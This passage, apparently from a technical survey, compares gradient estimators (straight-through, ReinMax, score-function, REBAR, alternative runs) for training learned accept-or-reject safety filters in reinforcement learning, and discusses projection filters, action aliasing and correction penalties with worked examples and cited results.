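Jang and colleagues note that lowering the temperature τ brings choices closer to hard ones but increases the variance of the gradients. They start with a high τ and lower it during training, to a minimum of 0.5 in one task. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) found that the straight-through Gumbel estimator works best with τ at or below 1, while the plain straight-through estimator works best with τ at or above 1. The plain version samples the choice and differentiates its probabilities without the Gumbel noise.

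### ReinMax and its successors

Liu and colleagues also showed that when the decision is random, the plain straight-through estimator is a first-order approximation of the exact gradient. Suppose the filter accepts with probability p = σ((d − c_φ)/τ). The exact derivative of the average return with respect to the sigmoid's input is p(1 − p)·[R(a) − R(a_fallback)], a formula that Bengio and colleagues had derived for binary units. The straight-through estimator replaces the difference in returns with the slope of the return at whichever action ran, an approximation known in numerical analysis as Euler's method.

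ReinMax, the estimator that Liu and colleagues propose, averages the slopes at both ends, which is accurate to second order. It does so without running both actions. The forward pass samples a decision D as usual. The backward pass combines two straight-through estimates that share the same slope but use different probabilities:

ĝ_ReinMax = 2·ĝ_ST(½(π + D)) − ½·ĝ_ST(π)

Here π is the vector of choice probabilities, D is the sampled choice written as a vector of zeros and a single one, and ĝ_ST(q) is the straight-through estimate with probabilities q in its backward pass. For an accept-or-reject filter, the formula reduces to two cases:

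after acceptance: ½(1 − p) · R′(a) · (a − a_fallback)

after rejection: ½p · R′(a_fallback) · (a − a_fallback)

Multiplying either by −∇c_φ/τ gives the gradient for the cost predictor. A less likely decision gets more weight when it occurs, so both slopes count equally on average.

For the return 3x² − 2x and p = 0.2, the exact derivative is 0.16. The straight-through estimator gives 0.64 after acceptance and −0.32 after rejection. Its average is −0.128, so training would lower the probability of the better action. ReinMax gives 1.6 and −0.2 in the same two cases, which average exactly 0.16, but its variance is 0.52, compared with 0.15 for the straight-through estimator.

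ReinMax's advantage is largest when most proposals have acceptance probabilities on the same side of one half, as they do here. When predicted costs are evenly spread around the threshold, the straight-through estimator already weights the two slopes equally across the whole set of proposals. If a simulator can run both actions from the same state, no slopes are needed.

*Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) shows that ReinMax amounts to the trapezoidal rule, which estimates the area under a curve from its two end points. Wang and Bui tested other weightings of the end points, and equal weights worked best. A more accurate rule would need the slope halfway between the two choices, or second derivatives.

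The main concern with ReinMax is its variance. In one trained image model, the standard deviation of the ReinMax gradient was 7.4, compared with 2.7 for the straight-through estimator. Most of the excess comes from the first term of the ReinMax formula, in which the probabilities depend on the sampled choice. Two proposed variants lower the variance but add some bias. ReinMax-Rao replaces the first term with an average over several Gumbel noise draws consistent with the choice. ReinMax-CV keeps the term but subtracts a correlated quantity and adds back an estimate of its mean. Methods that average over noise draws, as ReinMax-Rao does, run about three times slower than the others.

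Wang and Bui compared the estimators by training variational autoencoders, which compress images into a code and reconstruct them, on handwritten digits. The codes consisted of discrete variables and came in six sizes. The table gives the loss on test images for three of these sizes, which are written as categories × variables. Lower loss is better.

| Estimator | 8 × 4 | 4 × 24 | 64 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
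| Straight-through | 137.0 | 113.6 | 115.5 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 128.7 | 103.8 | 106.0 |
| ReinMax | 127.3 | 102.3 | 103.4 |
| ReinMax-Rao | 126.6 | 103.3 | 102.8 |
| ReinMax-CV | 126.6 | 102.5 | 103.0 |

One of the new variants had the lowest test loss in five of the six sizes, and ReinMax had the lowest in the 4 × 24 setting. The differences among these three are small compared with the gap between any of them and the plain straight-through estimator. ReinMax-Rao did best with the most categories per variable, and Wang and Bui take this as a sign that low variance matters more in large problems. They also note that ReinMax has done worse than unbiased estimators, such as the score-function estimator, on simpler problems with few variables. A filter that makes one yes-or-no decision per step may be closer to that case, although it makes many such decisions over a long episode.

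### Training on decisions that never occur

During training, a relaxed filter executes blends of the proposal and the fallback, but the hard rule used at deployment executes only one or the other. If a blend does better than both, training can lower the loss by producing blends.

For example, suppose 3x² − 2x is a loss to minimise instead of a return. Accepting gives a loss of 1 and rejecting gives a loss of 0, so the filter should always reject. But the blend at x = 1/3 has a loss of −1/3, lower than either real option. A flexible predictor can reach that blend by setting the predicted cost 0.69τ above the threshold d. In use, the filter rejects the action and the loss is 0, so the improvement seen in training disappears. The predicted cost is also only 0.007 above d if τ = 0.01, so a small error in it can turn the rejection into an acceptance.

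Lowering the temperature τ does not reliably prevent this. If the predictions stay fixed, the relaxed gradient approaches the exact one as τ falls, but training changes the predictions and can keep them inside the band as it narrows.

Aronsson and Chehreghani encountered the problem in a system that decides, for each case, which measurements to acquire before making a prediction, such as which tests to order for a patient. During relaxed training, the system can acquire 30% of a blood test, and later decisions can then depend on partial results that no real patient will have. To prevent this, they use a straight-through forward pass, so the system acquires each measurement completely or not at all. They lower τ in stages from 0.8 to 0.02 during training.

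The evidence that a hard forward pass improves results is mixed. When Aronsson and Chehreghani trained with fully relaxed acquisitions, performance sometimes matched the full method, and removing a term that encourages exploration hurt performance more clearly. In the original experiments by Jang and colleagues, the relaxation did better than its straight-through form even though they tested both with hard choices. In an image model with 20 ten-way variables, the relaxation had a test loss of 101.5, compared with 107.8 for the straight-through form. These results are weak evidence about filters, because an image decoder may tolerate blended codes in training better than a robot tolerates blended actions.

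Another option is to blend outcomes instead of actions, with the loss Ã·R(a) + (1 − Ã)·R(a_fallback). Both terms are outcomes of real actions, and the gradient contains the true difference between them. However, the computation grows quickly, because every decision splits the episode into two branches and each branch splits again at the next step. Aronsson and Chehreghani use this form for the decision to stop acquiring measurements. Stopping ends the episode, so only one branch continues and little extra computation is needed. A filter whose fallback ends the task, by braking to a halt or handing over to a human, has the same structure.

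A hard forward pass prevents blends of accepting and rejecting, but the gradient still pushes towards them. With the same loss, the slope after a rejection is −2, so straight-through updates lower the predicted cost until the filter accepts. The slope is then 4, so the next updates raise the predicted cost until the filter rejects again, and the prediction keeps crossing the threshold. Sampling the decision with acceptance probability p does not fix this. The average slope is then 6p − 2, which is zero at p = 1/3, so training settles on accepting a third of the time even though accepting raises the loss by 1. ReinMax averages the two slopes to 1 at every p, so it moves p towards zero.

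### Hard switching in a heating network

*Differentiable Hybrid-Action Neural Feedback Control for District Heating Networks* (Kirsch, Sgadari and colleagues, 2026) shows similar behaviour in a larger system. It trains a neural network to run a plant that heats four consumers through shared pipes, using a gas boiler, an electric boiler and a hot-water tank. Every five minutes the network makes hard choices, such as whether the electric boiler is on and whether the tank charges, discharges or stays idle. It also sets temperatures, flows and power within the limits of the chosen mode.

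The hard choices use the straight-through Gumbel form. During training, the controller samples a mode and applies it in full, while the gradient passes through the soft weights of all modes. The temperature starts at 2 and falls by 1% per epoch until it reaches its minimum of 0.1, after about 300 of the 1,200 epochs. Back-propagation runs through all 576 steps (48 hours) of each training run.

The gradient requires a differentiable model of the plant, so Kirsch and colleagues fitted one to data from a detailed simulator. They warn that optimisation will lead to conditions where such a model is wrong if this lowers the loss, and they added penalties for physically impossible behaviour. A cost predictor trained through a learned model of the task would need similar protection.

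On the detailed simulator, the controller's average cost over 400 runs was €280, compared with €400 for a rule-based controller, a saving of 30%. This says little about the gradient estimator, because the rule-based controller ran its boilers by the clock and responded to prices only through the tank. A second experiment is more informative. Kirsch and colleagues trained the same controller with a deterministic straight-through estimator, which has the same hard forward pass and smooth backward pass but no Gumbel noise:

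| | Deterministic | With Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost over two days | €148.7 | €146.2 |
| Median number of switches of the electric boiler's power | 51.5 | 4 |
| Lowest and highest number of switches | 24 and 102 | 4 and 13 |

The costs were statistically indistinguishable, but the deterministic controller switched the boiler on and off about thirteen times as often. It alternated between off and full power to approximate an intermediate level. A switching penalty a hundred times larger did not stop this.

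The network's outputs explain the difference. The boiler is on when the network's score is above zero and off when it is below. In the deterministic controller, 48% of the scores were within 1 of zero, and the median distance from zero was 1.1. With noise in training, the median distance was 4.0 when the boiler was on and 12.2 when it was off. Kirsch and colleagues reason that noise often flips decisions close to the threshold, which raises the training cost, so the controller learns to keep its scores away from zero. Without noise, scores of 0.1 and 10 have the same effect, so a larger margin does not lower the training cost.

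If a cost predictor had wide margins, small prediction errors would seldom flip the filter's decision. But these margins come from the task loss and the noise, not from measured costs. In a safety filter, the same pressure would move predicted costs away from d even when an action's true cost is close to d, so the predictions could no longer be used as probabilities of failure.

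## When is a score-function estimator worth its variance?

Straight-through and relaxed estimators need the slope of the return with respect to the executed action. Running an action on a physical robot shows the engineer the outcome but not this slope. The score-function estimator needs only the outcome. It randomizes the filter's decision, then makes each decision more or less likely according to the outcome that followed. According to *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, several groups derived the estimator in the 1960s, one of them to design stable nuclear reactors. In reinforcement learning it is called REINFORCE.

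### Deriving the estimator

Suppose the filter accepts a proposal with probability p = σ((d − c_φ)/τ). The temperature τ now sets how random the decision is. For one proposal, the average return and its gradient are:

J = p·R(a) + (1 − p)·R(a_fallback)

∇J = R(a)·∇p − R(a_fallback)·∇p

Since ∇p = p·∇ln p, and likewise for 1 − p, the gradient is also an average over the two decisions:

∇J = p·[R(a)·∇ln p] + (1 − p)·[R(a_fallback)·∇ln(1 − p)]

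A single sampled decision A therefore gives an unbiased estimate, namely the observed return R times the gradient of the log-probability of that decision. For the sigmoid this is:

ĝ = −R · (A − p) · ∇c_φ/τ

When the return R is positive, the update lowers the predicted cost after an acceptance and raises it after a rejection. The formula contains no derivative of R, so R can come from a black-box simulator, a real robot or a human rating.

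A score-function estimator requires the accept-or-reject decision itself to be random. Noise in the policy's proposals is not enough, because its density does not depend on φ. With a hard rule, the log-probability of the decision that occurred is zero and stays zero under a small change in φ, so the gradient estimate is zero.

### Unbiased for which rule?

The score-function estimator is unbiased for the randomised rule, but the engineer will deploy the hard rule. In the running example, the estimator has the same average as the relaxation, so both have the same bias for the hard rule.

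Randomising the filter also means that some actions the hard rule would reject run during training. With d = 0.10 and τ = 0.01, the filter accepts a proposal with a predicted cost of 0.12 about 12% of the time. In the running example at τ = 0.1, 6.9% of all proposals run although the hard rule would reject them, which is about one in seven of the hard rule's rejections. At τ = 0.01, 0.7% do. These actions provide the information about what lies beyond the boundary, but some of them are false acceptances. An engineer can collect them in simulation or put a fixed second filter behind the random one. The second filter then counts as part of the environment, and the estimator remains unbiased for the combination, provided the second filter does not depend on φ.

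### What outcomes provide that slopes do not

For the earlier return 3x² − 2x, with the fallback at 0, the proposal at 1 and p = 0.2, the score-function estimate is 0.8 after an acceptance and 0 after a rejection. It averages to the exact derivative, 0.16. Its variance is 0.10, compared with 0.52 for ReinMax and 0.15 for the straight-through estimator.

The score-function estimator has a larger advantage when the return jumps. For the robot arm whose return drops by 100 when it hits an obstacle, both slope-based estimates were zero. With p = 0.5, the score-function estimate is −50 after an acceptance and 0 after a rejection, which averages to the true gradient of −25.

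*OR-Transformer* (2026), an inventory-control system, decides at each step whether to place a joint order, which incurs a fixed cost, and how much of each item to buy. It trains the yes-or-no decision with a score-function gradient and the quantities by back-propagation through the inventory equations. A variant with the same network type trained the quantities with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method that also learns from sampled returns. That variant diverged at 64 items, whereas the full method was stable up to 1,024. The comparison did not test other ways to train the yes-or-no decision, but it does show that a score-function gradient can train a yes-or-no decision like a filter's at every step of a large problem.

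### Where the variance comes from

In the running example, a single score-function estimate has a variance of 0.75 at τ = 0.1 and 3.3 at τ = 0.01, compared with 0.06 and 0.98 for the relaxation. With the score-function estimator, a standard error of 1% takes about 120,000 samples at τ = 0.1 and 530,000 at τ = 0.01. As τ falls further, the ratio of its variance to the relaxation's approaches three.

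That example favors the estimator because a rejection returns exactly zero. If the robot also earned a return of 1 whether the filter accepted or rejected, the gradient would not change, but at τ = 0.1 the variance would rise from 0.75 to 14.3, because the estimator multiplies the whole return by the score.

Long episodes have the same problem on a larger scale. An episode contributes one term per decision:

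ĝ = −(1/τ) · Σ_t G_t · (A_t − p_t) · ∇c_φ(s_t,a_t)

G_t, the return from step t onwards, includes the effects of every later decision and every random event. Arya, Schauer and colleagues (2022) report in *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* that when the outcome is the number of successes in n independent yes-or-no trials, the variance of the score-function estimate is of order n³.

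Estimating the gradient is even harder when accidents are rare. If one in a thousand accepted actions causes a collision and p = 0.5 at every decision, estimating the collisions' contribution to the gradient to within 10% takes about 200,000 decisions, since only about 100 of them will end in a collision. Subtracting a baseline, the usual way to lower variance, hardly helps because the baseline cannot predict which accepted actions will cause a collision.

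### Baselines

A baseline b is a number subtracted from the return:

ĝ = −(R − b) · (A − p) · ∇c_φ/τ

The baseline b may depend on the state and the proposal but not on the sampled decision A. Given the state and the proposal, A − p averages zero, so b does not change the average estimate.

The obvious choice is the expected return, p·R(a) + (1 − p)·R(a_fallback). In the running example it helps little: the variance falls from 0.75 to 0.57 at τ = 0.1, and from 3.3 to 3.1 at τ = 0.01. For a yes-or-no decision, the best baseline swaps the weights:

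b = (1 − p)·R(a) + p·R(a_fallback)

With this value, acceptance and rejection give the same estimate, −p(1 − p)·[R(a) − R(a_fallback)]·∇c_φ/τ, so the random decision adds no variance at all. Only the variation between proposals remains. Even a well-chosen constant does better than the expected return at τ = 0.01 and below. The table uses 0.125, half the gain at the threshold:

| τ | Variance, no baseline | Constant baseline of 0.125 | Best baseline |
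|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 31 | 16 | 10 |

The last column equals the variance of the relaxation. Reaching it requires knowing in advance the return after accepting and the return after rejecting, which in practice would be estimated with a learned critic. An error in this critic raises the variance of the score-function estimator but does not change its average. If a straight-through estimator takes its slope from a critic, an error in that slope biases the gradient. This is a good reason to use a critic of uncertain accuracy as a baseline rather than as the source of the slope.

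### REBAR and RELAX

A more elaborate correction uses the relaxation itself. Tucker, Mnih and colleagues (2017), in *REBAR*, start from the score-function estimate, subtract a relaxed version that is strongly correlated with it, and add back the relaxed version's gradient, which back-propagation can estimate with low variance. Applied to a filter, the steps are:

1. Draw v uniformly from [0,1] and set z = (d − c_φ)/τ + ln(v/(1 − v)). Accept if z ≥ 0, which happens with probability p.
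2. Run the chosen action and record the return R.
3. Draw a second value z̃ from the distribution of z given the decision just made.
4. Evaluate a differentiable function Q at the soft decisions σ(z/λ) and σ(z̃/λ), where λ is a separate temperature for the relaxation. Q(w) stands for the return when the executed action puts weight w on the proposal and 1 − w on the fallback.
5. Combine these, with P(A) for the probability of the decision and η for the strength of the correction:

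ĝ = [R − η·Q(σ(z̃/λ))]·∇ln P(A) + η·∇Q(σ(z/λ)) − η·∇Q(σ(z̃/λ))

The terms that contain Q average to zero for any λ and η, so training can adjust both to minimise the variance without adding bias. In the original version, Q is the true outcome function, which must be differentiable and defined for blended actions. Tucker and colleagues point out that a learned critic can replace it, which would make the method usable in reinforcement learning. Grover, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) note in *Variational Rejection Sampling* that RELAX generalises REBAR with a more flexible parametric correction. RELAX learns the correcting function to reduce variance, so the outcome function can be a black box.

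Tucker and colleagues illustrate the danger of bias with a problem that has one random binary variable b and the loss (b − 0.45)², which is minimized by always choosing b = 0. Training with the relaxed estimator settled on a random mixture of 0 and 1, while training with each unbiased estimator they tested led to b = 0. Lowering the relaxation's temperature was enough to fix this in their example. In networks of binary units trained on images of handwritten characters, REBAR had the lowest variance of the unbiased estimators, but it took about twice as much computation per step as the relaxation.

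Those networks have layers of 200 binary units, too many to try every combination. A filter makes one decision at a time, and a critic that can score a blended action can also score the proposal and the fallback. The best baseline needs only those two scores, so REBAR seems to add little for an accept-or-reject filter. REBAR also requires a lot of computation for long chains of decisions, because its basic multilayer form needs one extra pass through the model per layer, which for a filter would mean one per time step.

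### Running the other decision

A simulator that can restore a saved state allows a different approach. Arya and colleagues track what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way. For a decision with acceptance probability p, one version of their estimator does nothing after an acceptance. After a rejection, it also runs the proposed action and returns:

ĝ = −p · [R(a) − R(a_fallback)] · ∇c_φ/τ

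Rejections occur with probability 1 − p, so the average is exact. The two runs share random numbers where possible, so anything the decision does not affect cancels in the difference. For n independent trials, this reduces the variance from order n³ to order n. Pruning discards alternative runs along the way, which keeps the extra computation from growing with the number of decisions. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) traces the idea to smoothed perturbation analysis, a method from the 1980s.

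Arya and colleagues also derive the straight-through estimator as a special case of their method.

### Filters that draw again

For a resampling filter with randomised acceptance, the distribution of executed actions in state s is:

q(a|s) = π_θ(a|s) · p(s,a) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the average acceptance probability over the policy's proposals, and the filter needs 1/Z draws on average. Because φ affects Z as well as p, the score has a second part, −∇ln Z. This normalising term equals minus the average of ∇ln p over the executed actions, so the gradient is a covariance over those actions:

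∇J = −(1/τ) · Cov[R, (1 − p)·∇c_φ]

The hard rule has a matching boundary formula. In a single state, with p(d) again the density of predicted costs at the threshold:

∇J = −(p(d)/Z) · E[(R − J)·∇c_φ | c_φ = d]

The average accepted outcome J replaces the fallback's outcome. In the running example with resampling, the gain at the threshold is 0.25, the average accepted gain is 0.083 and half the proposals pass. The gradient is therefore (0.25 − 0.083)/0.5 = 0.33. Without the normalising term, it would be 0.5.

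The same distribution appears in Bayesian statistics, where Grover and colleagues used a smooth accept-or-reject test to bring a simple distribution closer to a complicated one. In *Reparameterized Variational Rejection Sampling*, Jankowiak and Phan (2023) derive a low-variance gradient by back-propagation for the parameters of the proposal distribution, but the gradient for parameters inside the acceptance test still includes a covariance of the kind above. They print this term with a minus sign, but differentiating their objective gives a plus. In their experiments they could drop the term at the cost of some bias, because their parameters also affect the objective directly. A cost predictor affects the return only through acceptance, so dropping the covariance would leave no gradient.

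Jankowiak and Phan need at least two accepted samples to estimate a covariance. A robot can execute only one action from a given state, but one is enough. The normalising term involves only the policy and the predictor, so a second accepted draw a₂ can supply it without being executed:

ĝ = R(a₁) · [∇ln p(s,a₁) − ∇ln p(s,a₂)]

The estimator can also account for the normalising term by summing the scores of all the decisions made in a state, including rejections, because the average contribution of the rejected draws equals that term. This version also works when the sampler switches to a fallback after a fixed number of draws.

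Naesseth, Ruiz and colleagues (2016), in *Reparameterization Gradients through Acceptance-Rejection Sampling Algorithms*, integrate out the accept-or-reject step, back-propagate through the accepted draw and add a score-type correction. This does not directly give a better estimator for a safety filter, because their samplers produce known distributions, such as the gamma, whose density they can evaluate. A filter's acceptance step defines a distribution whose density contains the unknown Z. The method also needs a differentiable outcome.

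Bauer and Mnih (2018), in *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders*, come closest to training a filter of this kind, learning a neural acceptance function jointly with an image model. Their results show two problems. Multiplying every acceptance probability by the same constant leaves the executed distribution unchanged, so the objective does not penalize low acceptance. With unlimited resampling, their trained sampler accepted about 2 proposals in a million. Also, when Z was small, estimates from few samples were noisy, and those of ln Z were substantially biased.

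They address the low acceptance rate by capping the number of draws and accepting the last one whatever its score. With a cap of 100, the trained acceptance rate was 0.014, so about 25% of the time the first 99 draws all fail and the sampler returns the 100th unscreened. This is acceptable in an image model, but a safety filter needs a fallback for when the first 99 draws fail. Jankowiak and Phan instead move the threshold until a target share of proposals passes, which would make a safety filter faster but less protective.

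### Choosing an estimator

The choice depends mainly on what the engineer can observe. If only the executed action's outcome is available, or if outcomes change abruptly, the score-function estimator with a critic as baseline is the natural choice. If a simulator can run both actions from the same state, comparing their outcomes is better than sampling one action or using slopes. Relaxed and straight-through estimators make sense when the simulator is differentiable and the return is smooth. In the table, "smoothing bias" is the error from smoothing the threshold.

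| Estimator | What it needs | Bias for the hard rule | Variance | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary formula | Both outcomes at the threshold; density of predicted costs there | None if it finds every crossing | No growth from a temperature or step size | Restorable simulator, simple boundary |
| Regression at the threshold | Recorded outcomes on both sides | Some, from cases near the boundary | Falls with more data | Recorded data only |
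| Finite differences | Two runs per parameter | Shrinks with h² | Grows as 1/h with shared random numbers, 1/h² without | A handful of parameters |
| Straight-through, identity | Slope of the return | Large; can reverse the direction | Low | Not advisable for a filter |
| Straight-through, sigmoid | Slope at the executed action | Smoothing bias, plus a slope error that remains at low τ | Grows as 1/τ | Differentiable simulator, nearly quadratic return |
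| Relaxation | Slope at blended actions | Smoothing bias; training can exploit blends | Grows as 1/τ | Differentiable simulator in which blends make sense |
| ReinMax | Slope at the executed action; random decisions | Smoothing bias; no slope error for quadratic returns | Higher than straight-through | Smooth return, acceptance probabilities far from one half |
| Score function with baseline | Outcome of the executed action; random decisions | Smoothing bias only | Grows as 1/τ and with episode length; a good baseline cuts it | Real robots, black-box simulators, abrupt outcomes |
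| REBAR, RELAX | As above, plus a differentiable outcome function or a learned substitute | Smoothing bias only | Low if the function tracks the outcome | Many simultaneous decisions |
| Alternative runs | Simulator that can replay the other decision; random decisions | Smoothing bias only | Much lower than the score function over many decisions | Restorable simulator, long episodes |
| Covariance form | Outcome of one executed action; extra draws from the policy | Smoothing bias only | Grows as acceptance becomes rare | Resampling filters |

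## How is a policy trained when a filter may change its actions?

The estimators above supply gradients for φ. Most work on learning with a filter instead trains the policy's parameters θ, while the filter stays fixed or learns from its own loss. This is difficult when the filter changes a proposal, because the robot then executes an action the policy did not choose, and the outcome gives little information about how to improve the proposal.

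### Two places for the filter

An engineer can treat the filter as part of the environment, as Recovery RL does, and record each outcome with the proposed action a, even if the filter replaced it. No gradient then passes through the filter, so any reinforcement learning algorithm works unchanged.

The alternative is to make the filter the last layer of the policy. The algorithm then records the outcome under ã, and the gradient reaches θ through the filter's own derivative:

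∂R/∂θ = (∂R/∂ã) · (∂ã/∂a) · (∂a/∂θ)

Computing the middle factor requires a differentiable filter, which is usually a projection in practice. At every step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the ã that minimises ½‖ã − a‖² subject to the safety constraints. With linear constraints, this is a quadratic program, and a quadratic-program layer can differentiate the solution without tracing the solver's steps. The solution satisfies a known set of optimality equations, and the implicit function theorem gives the rate at which ã must change with a to keep satisfying them.

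For a single linear constraint n·ã ≤ b, no solver is needed:

ã = a − n · max(0, n·a − b)/‖n‖²

When the filter corrects the action, the derivative is the matrix I − n·nᵀ/‖n‖², which keeps changes in a along the boundary and removes changes perpendicular to it.

### Action aliasing

Suppose an action (x, y) is safe if and only if x ≤ 1. Projection turns the proposals (2, 2), (3, 2) and (5, 2) into (1, 2), so they all earn the same return. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

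Let the return be R = −(x − 0.5)² − y², so the best action is (0.5, 0), well inside the safe region. The policy proposes (3, 2) and the robot executes (1, 2). At the executed action, the slope of the return is (−1, −4), so both components should fall. The projection's derivative, or Jacobian, is

∂ã/∂a = [0 0; 0 1]

This matrix has rank 1 instead of 2, and the gradient that reaches the policy is (0, −4). Training brings y down to 0 and leaves x at 3. The robot then executes (1, 0), with a return of −0.25 instead of 0.

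Counting the filter as part of the environment moves the problem into the critic, the learned function that predicts the return of an action. A perfect critic would assign the same value to all proposals with x ≥ 1 and the same y, and its slope at (3, 2) would also be (0, −4). But a neural network trained on samples tends to round off the kink at x = 1, and this error can leave some slope on the unsafe side that pulls proposals back. Markgraf and colleagues argue that such critic errors can help, whereas the Jacobian's rank deficiency is always present.

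Corners make aliasing worse. With the added constraint y ≤ 1, the proposal (3, 2) projects to the corner (1, 1). Every proposal with x and y both above 1 projects to the same corner, so the Jacobian is zero and training stops. This can happen even if the best safe action is elsewhere on the boundary.

Aliasing is most severe when the filter replaces rejected actions, because every rejected proposal in a given state leads to the same fallback. Random exploration helps only near the boundary. If the policy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 to x, the filter accepts about one proposal in six when the mean is x = 1.5, but only about one in 30,000 when the mean is x = 3.

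### When the arrangement makes no difference

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is part of the environment or part of the policy. Any policy that proposes actions to a filtered environment has a counterpart with the filter built in that executes the same actions. Conversely, any safe policy can act in the filtered environment, because projection does not change safe actions.

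The second result is that some algorithms make identical parameter updates at every training step under both arrangements. The algorithm must use a stochastic policy and a critic that values states rather than actions, as A2C, a standard actor-critic method, does. A2C multiplies the gradient of an action's log-probability by an estimate of how much better than expected the outcome was. It computes this estimate from rewards and state values, neither of which depends on which action the algorithm records.

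Gros, Zanon and Bemporad showed in 2020 that the log-probability of the original proposal gives an unbiased gradient even when the filter is part of the policy, so the two updates are the same. This avoids the need for the log-probability of the executed action, which has no ordinary density because projection concentrates probability on the boundary. The proof covers methods that follow directly from the policy gradient theorem, but not PPO or soft actor-critic, which modify it.

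The arrangements do differ for deterministic policies whose critic takes the action as an input. Markgraf and colleagues tested these with TD3, a widely used algorithm of that type, on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor in a vertical plane, and steering a point-like "seeker" around obstacles to a goal. Each result covers seven training runs. Returns closer to zero are better:

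| TD3 with projection | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in the environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 |
| The same, with a correction penalty in the reward | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 |
| Filter in the policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 |
| The same, with a distance loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 |
| The same, with a penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 |

Without additions, treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better on the quadrotor and the seeker than treating it as part of the policy. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge. The difference was small on the pendulum, probably because the filter rarely intervened there. It intervened about four times per episode when it was in the policy and almost never when it was in the environment.

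The additions reversed the ranking of the two arrangements on the seeker and brought them close together on the quadrotor. In statistical tests, at least one of the improved versions with the filter in the policy always matched or beat the penalised version with the filter in the environment. The comparison somewhat favours the additions, because their results are for the best of four penalty weights. Results also varied widely, with standard deviations of 18 to 23 on the seeker. Differentiating the projection increased the computation needed for training by a factor of 2 to 10.

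All three tasks have only one or two action components and a convex set of safe actions computed from a known model. The results are good evidence about the mechanism, but weaker evidence about which arrangement would perform best on a robot with many joints and a learned filter.

### Penalties for corrected actions

The additions in the table all charge the policy for corrections. The usual charge is proportional to the squared distance between the proposal and the executed action:

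h = w · ‖a − ã‖²

In the example with x ≤ 1, this adds a slope of −2w(x − 1) on the unsafe side, which moves the proposal from x = 3 back towards the boundary.

There are three ways to use the charge. When the filter is part of the environment, the engineer subtracts h from the reward, and the critic learns its long-run effect. When the filter is part of the policy, subtracting h from the reward does not repair the Jacobian, so the charge has to reach the policy through a distance loss or a penalty critic. The distance loss adds h directly to the policy's loss for each sample. Its slope vanishes at the boundary, so in the example it can bring x to 1 but not to 0.5. Markgraf and colleagues propose the penalty critic, a second critic that predicts the discounted sum of future charges for a proposal. Its gradient reaches the policy without passing through the projection. Because its prediction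 includes later corrections, it can push a proposal past the boundary into the safe interior.

This fits the results. The penalty critic did better than the distance loss in the two balancing tasks, where the best action is often inside the safe set. The distance loss did better in the seeker task, where an obstacle always lies between start and goal and the best safe action is usually on the boundary of the safe set.

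A policy without random noise can, in principle, avoid a penalty without losing task performance by proposing exactly the action that the filter would have executed. If the policy is noisy, some proposals near the boundary will cross it by chance. The penalty then pushes the policy away from the boundary, even when the best route runs along it.

In the experiments, the weight w could greatly affect the return. With A2C, the plain pendulum policy had a return of −177. A reward penalty with w = 0.5 raised it to −25, but w = 2 gave −156. The distance loss gave returns between −7 and −8 at all four weights. On the seeker, every penalty lowered A2C's return, from −19 without one to −22 at w = 0.1 and −56 at w = 2. The number of interventions rose from 57 to 100 per episode, although the penalty was meant to reduce it. Since the penalty depends on the size of a correction, a policy may learn actions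 that need many small corrections.

Evidence from a physical system is more favourable to penalties. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often worked better than constant penalties or no penalty. They report that Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig confirmed this in 2024 through hardware experiments with quadrotors. It is therefore reasonable to try a small proportional penalty and check the task return and the intervention count separately, since either can get worse.

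Penalties can also help a policy learn to propose safe actions. Without a penalty, a policy trained behind a projection may learn proposals that are safe only because the filter corrects them. If the return in the example were −(x − 2)² − y², the proposals (1, 0) and (5, 0) would be equally good behind the filter, but only (1, 0) would be safe with the filter switched off.

### Gradients from a differentiable simulator

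Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study a setting in which the filter's derivative is hard to avoid. Their policies learn by back-propagation through a simulator, with no critic to estimate how the immediate reward depends on the action. For one step, the gradient with respect to the proposal is:

∂r/∂a = (∂r/∂ã + ∂r/∂s′ · ∂s′/∂ã) · ∂ã/∂a

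The first term in brackets is the direct effect of the executed action on the reward, and the second is its effect through the next state s′. Both are multiplied by the filter's Jacobian, so if the Jacobian removes a direction, both terms lose it.

Walter and colleagues require the executed action to vary continuously with the proposal, which rules out hard replacement. They also want a Jacobian of full rank everywhere and as few interventions as possible, but these two goals conflict in the safeguards they adapt. Projection to the boundary changes only unsafe proposals, but its Jacobian loses rank. Ray masking rescales actions, including safe ones, along lines from the centre of the safe set so that the whole range of possible actions fits inside it.

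Suppose all actions within 4 units of the centre are possible, and those within 1 unit are safe. Ray masking in its basic form divides every action by 4. The proposals (2, 0) and (3, 0) become (0.5, 0) and (0.75, 0), so they remain distinct, and the Jacobian has full rank. But the proposal (0.8, 0), which was already safe, also changes, to (0.2, 0).

Another solution is to keep the projection and change only its backward pass, as a straight-through estimator does. Walter and colleagues use custom backward passes as well as a modified mapping. A crude version treats the projection as the identity during the backward pass. In the first example, it passes on the full slope (−1, −4) at the proposal (3, 2), so x falls until the proposal enters the safe region and reaches the optimum at (0.5, 0). The executed actions are still projections, so the safety guarantee is unaffected. If the return is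 highest at x = 2 instead, the same rule keeps pushing the proposal further into the unsafe region. The robot still executes the best safe action, but the policy would take a long time to recover if the task changed.

Walter and colleagues found that, on three control tasks, safeguarded training achieved final performance at least as good as that of both unsafeguarded training and methods based on sampled returns, and needed no more interactions than either. Their guarantee relies on a verified safe set, which a learned cost predictor does not provide.

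### A closed-form shield on a learned critic

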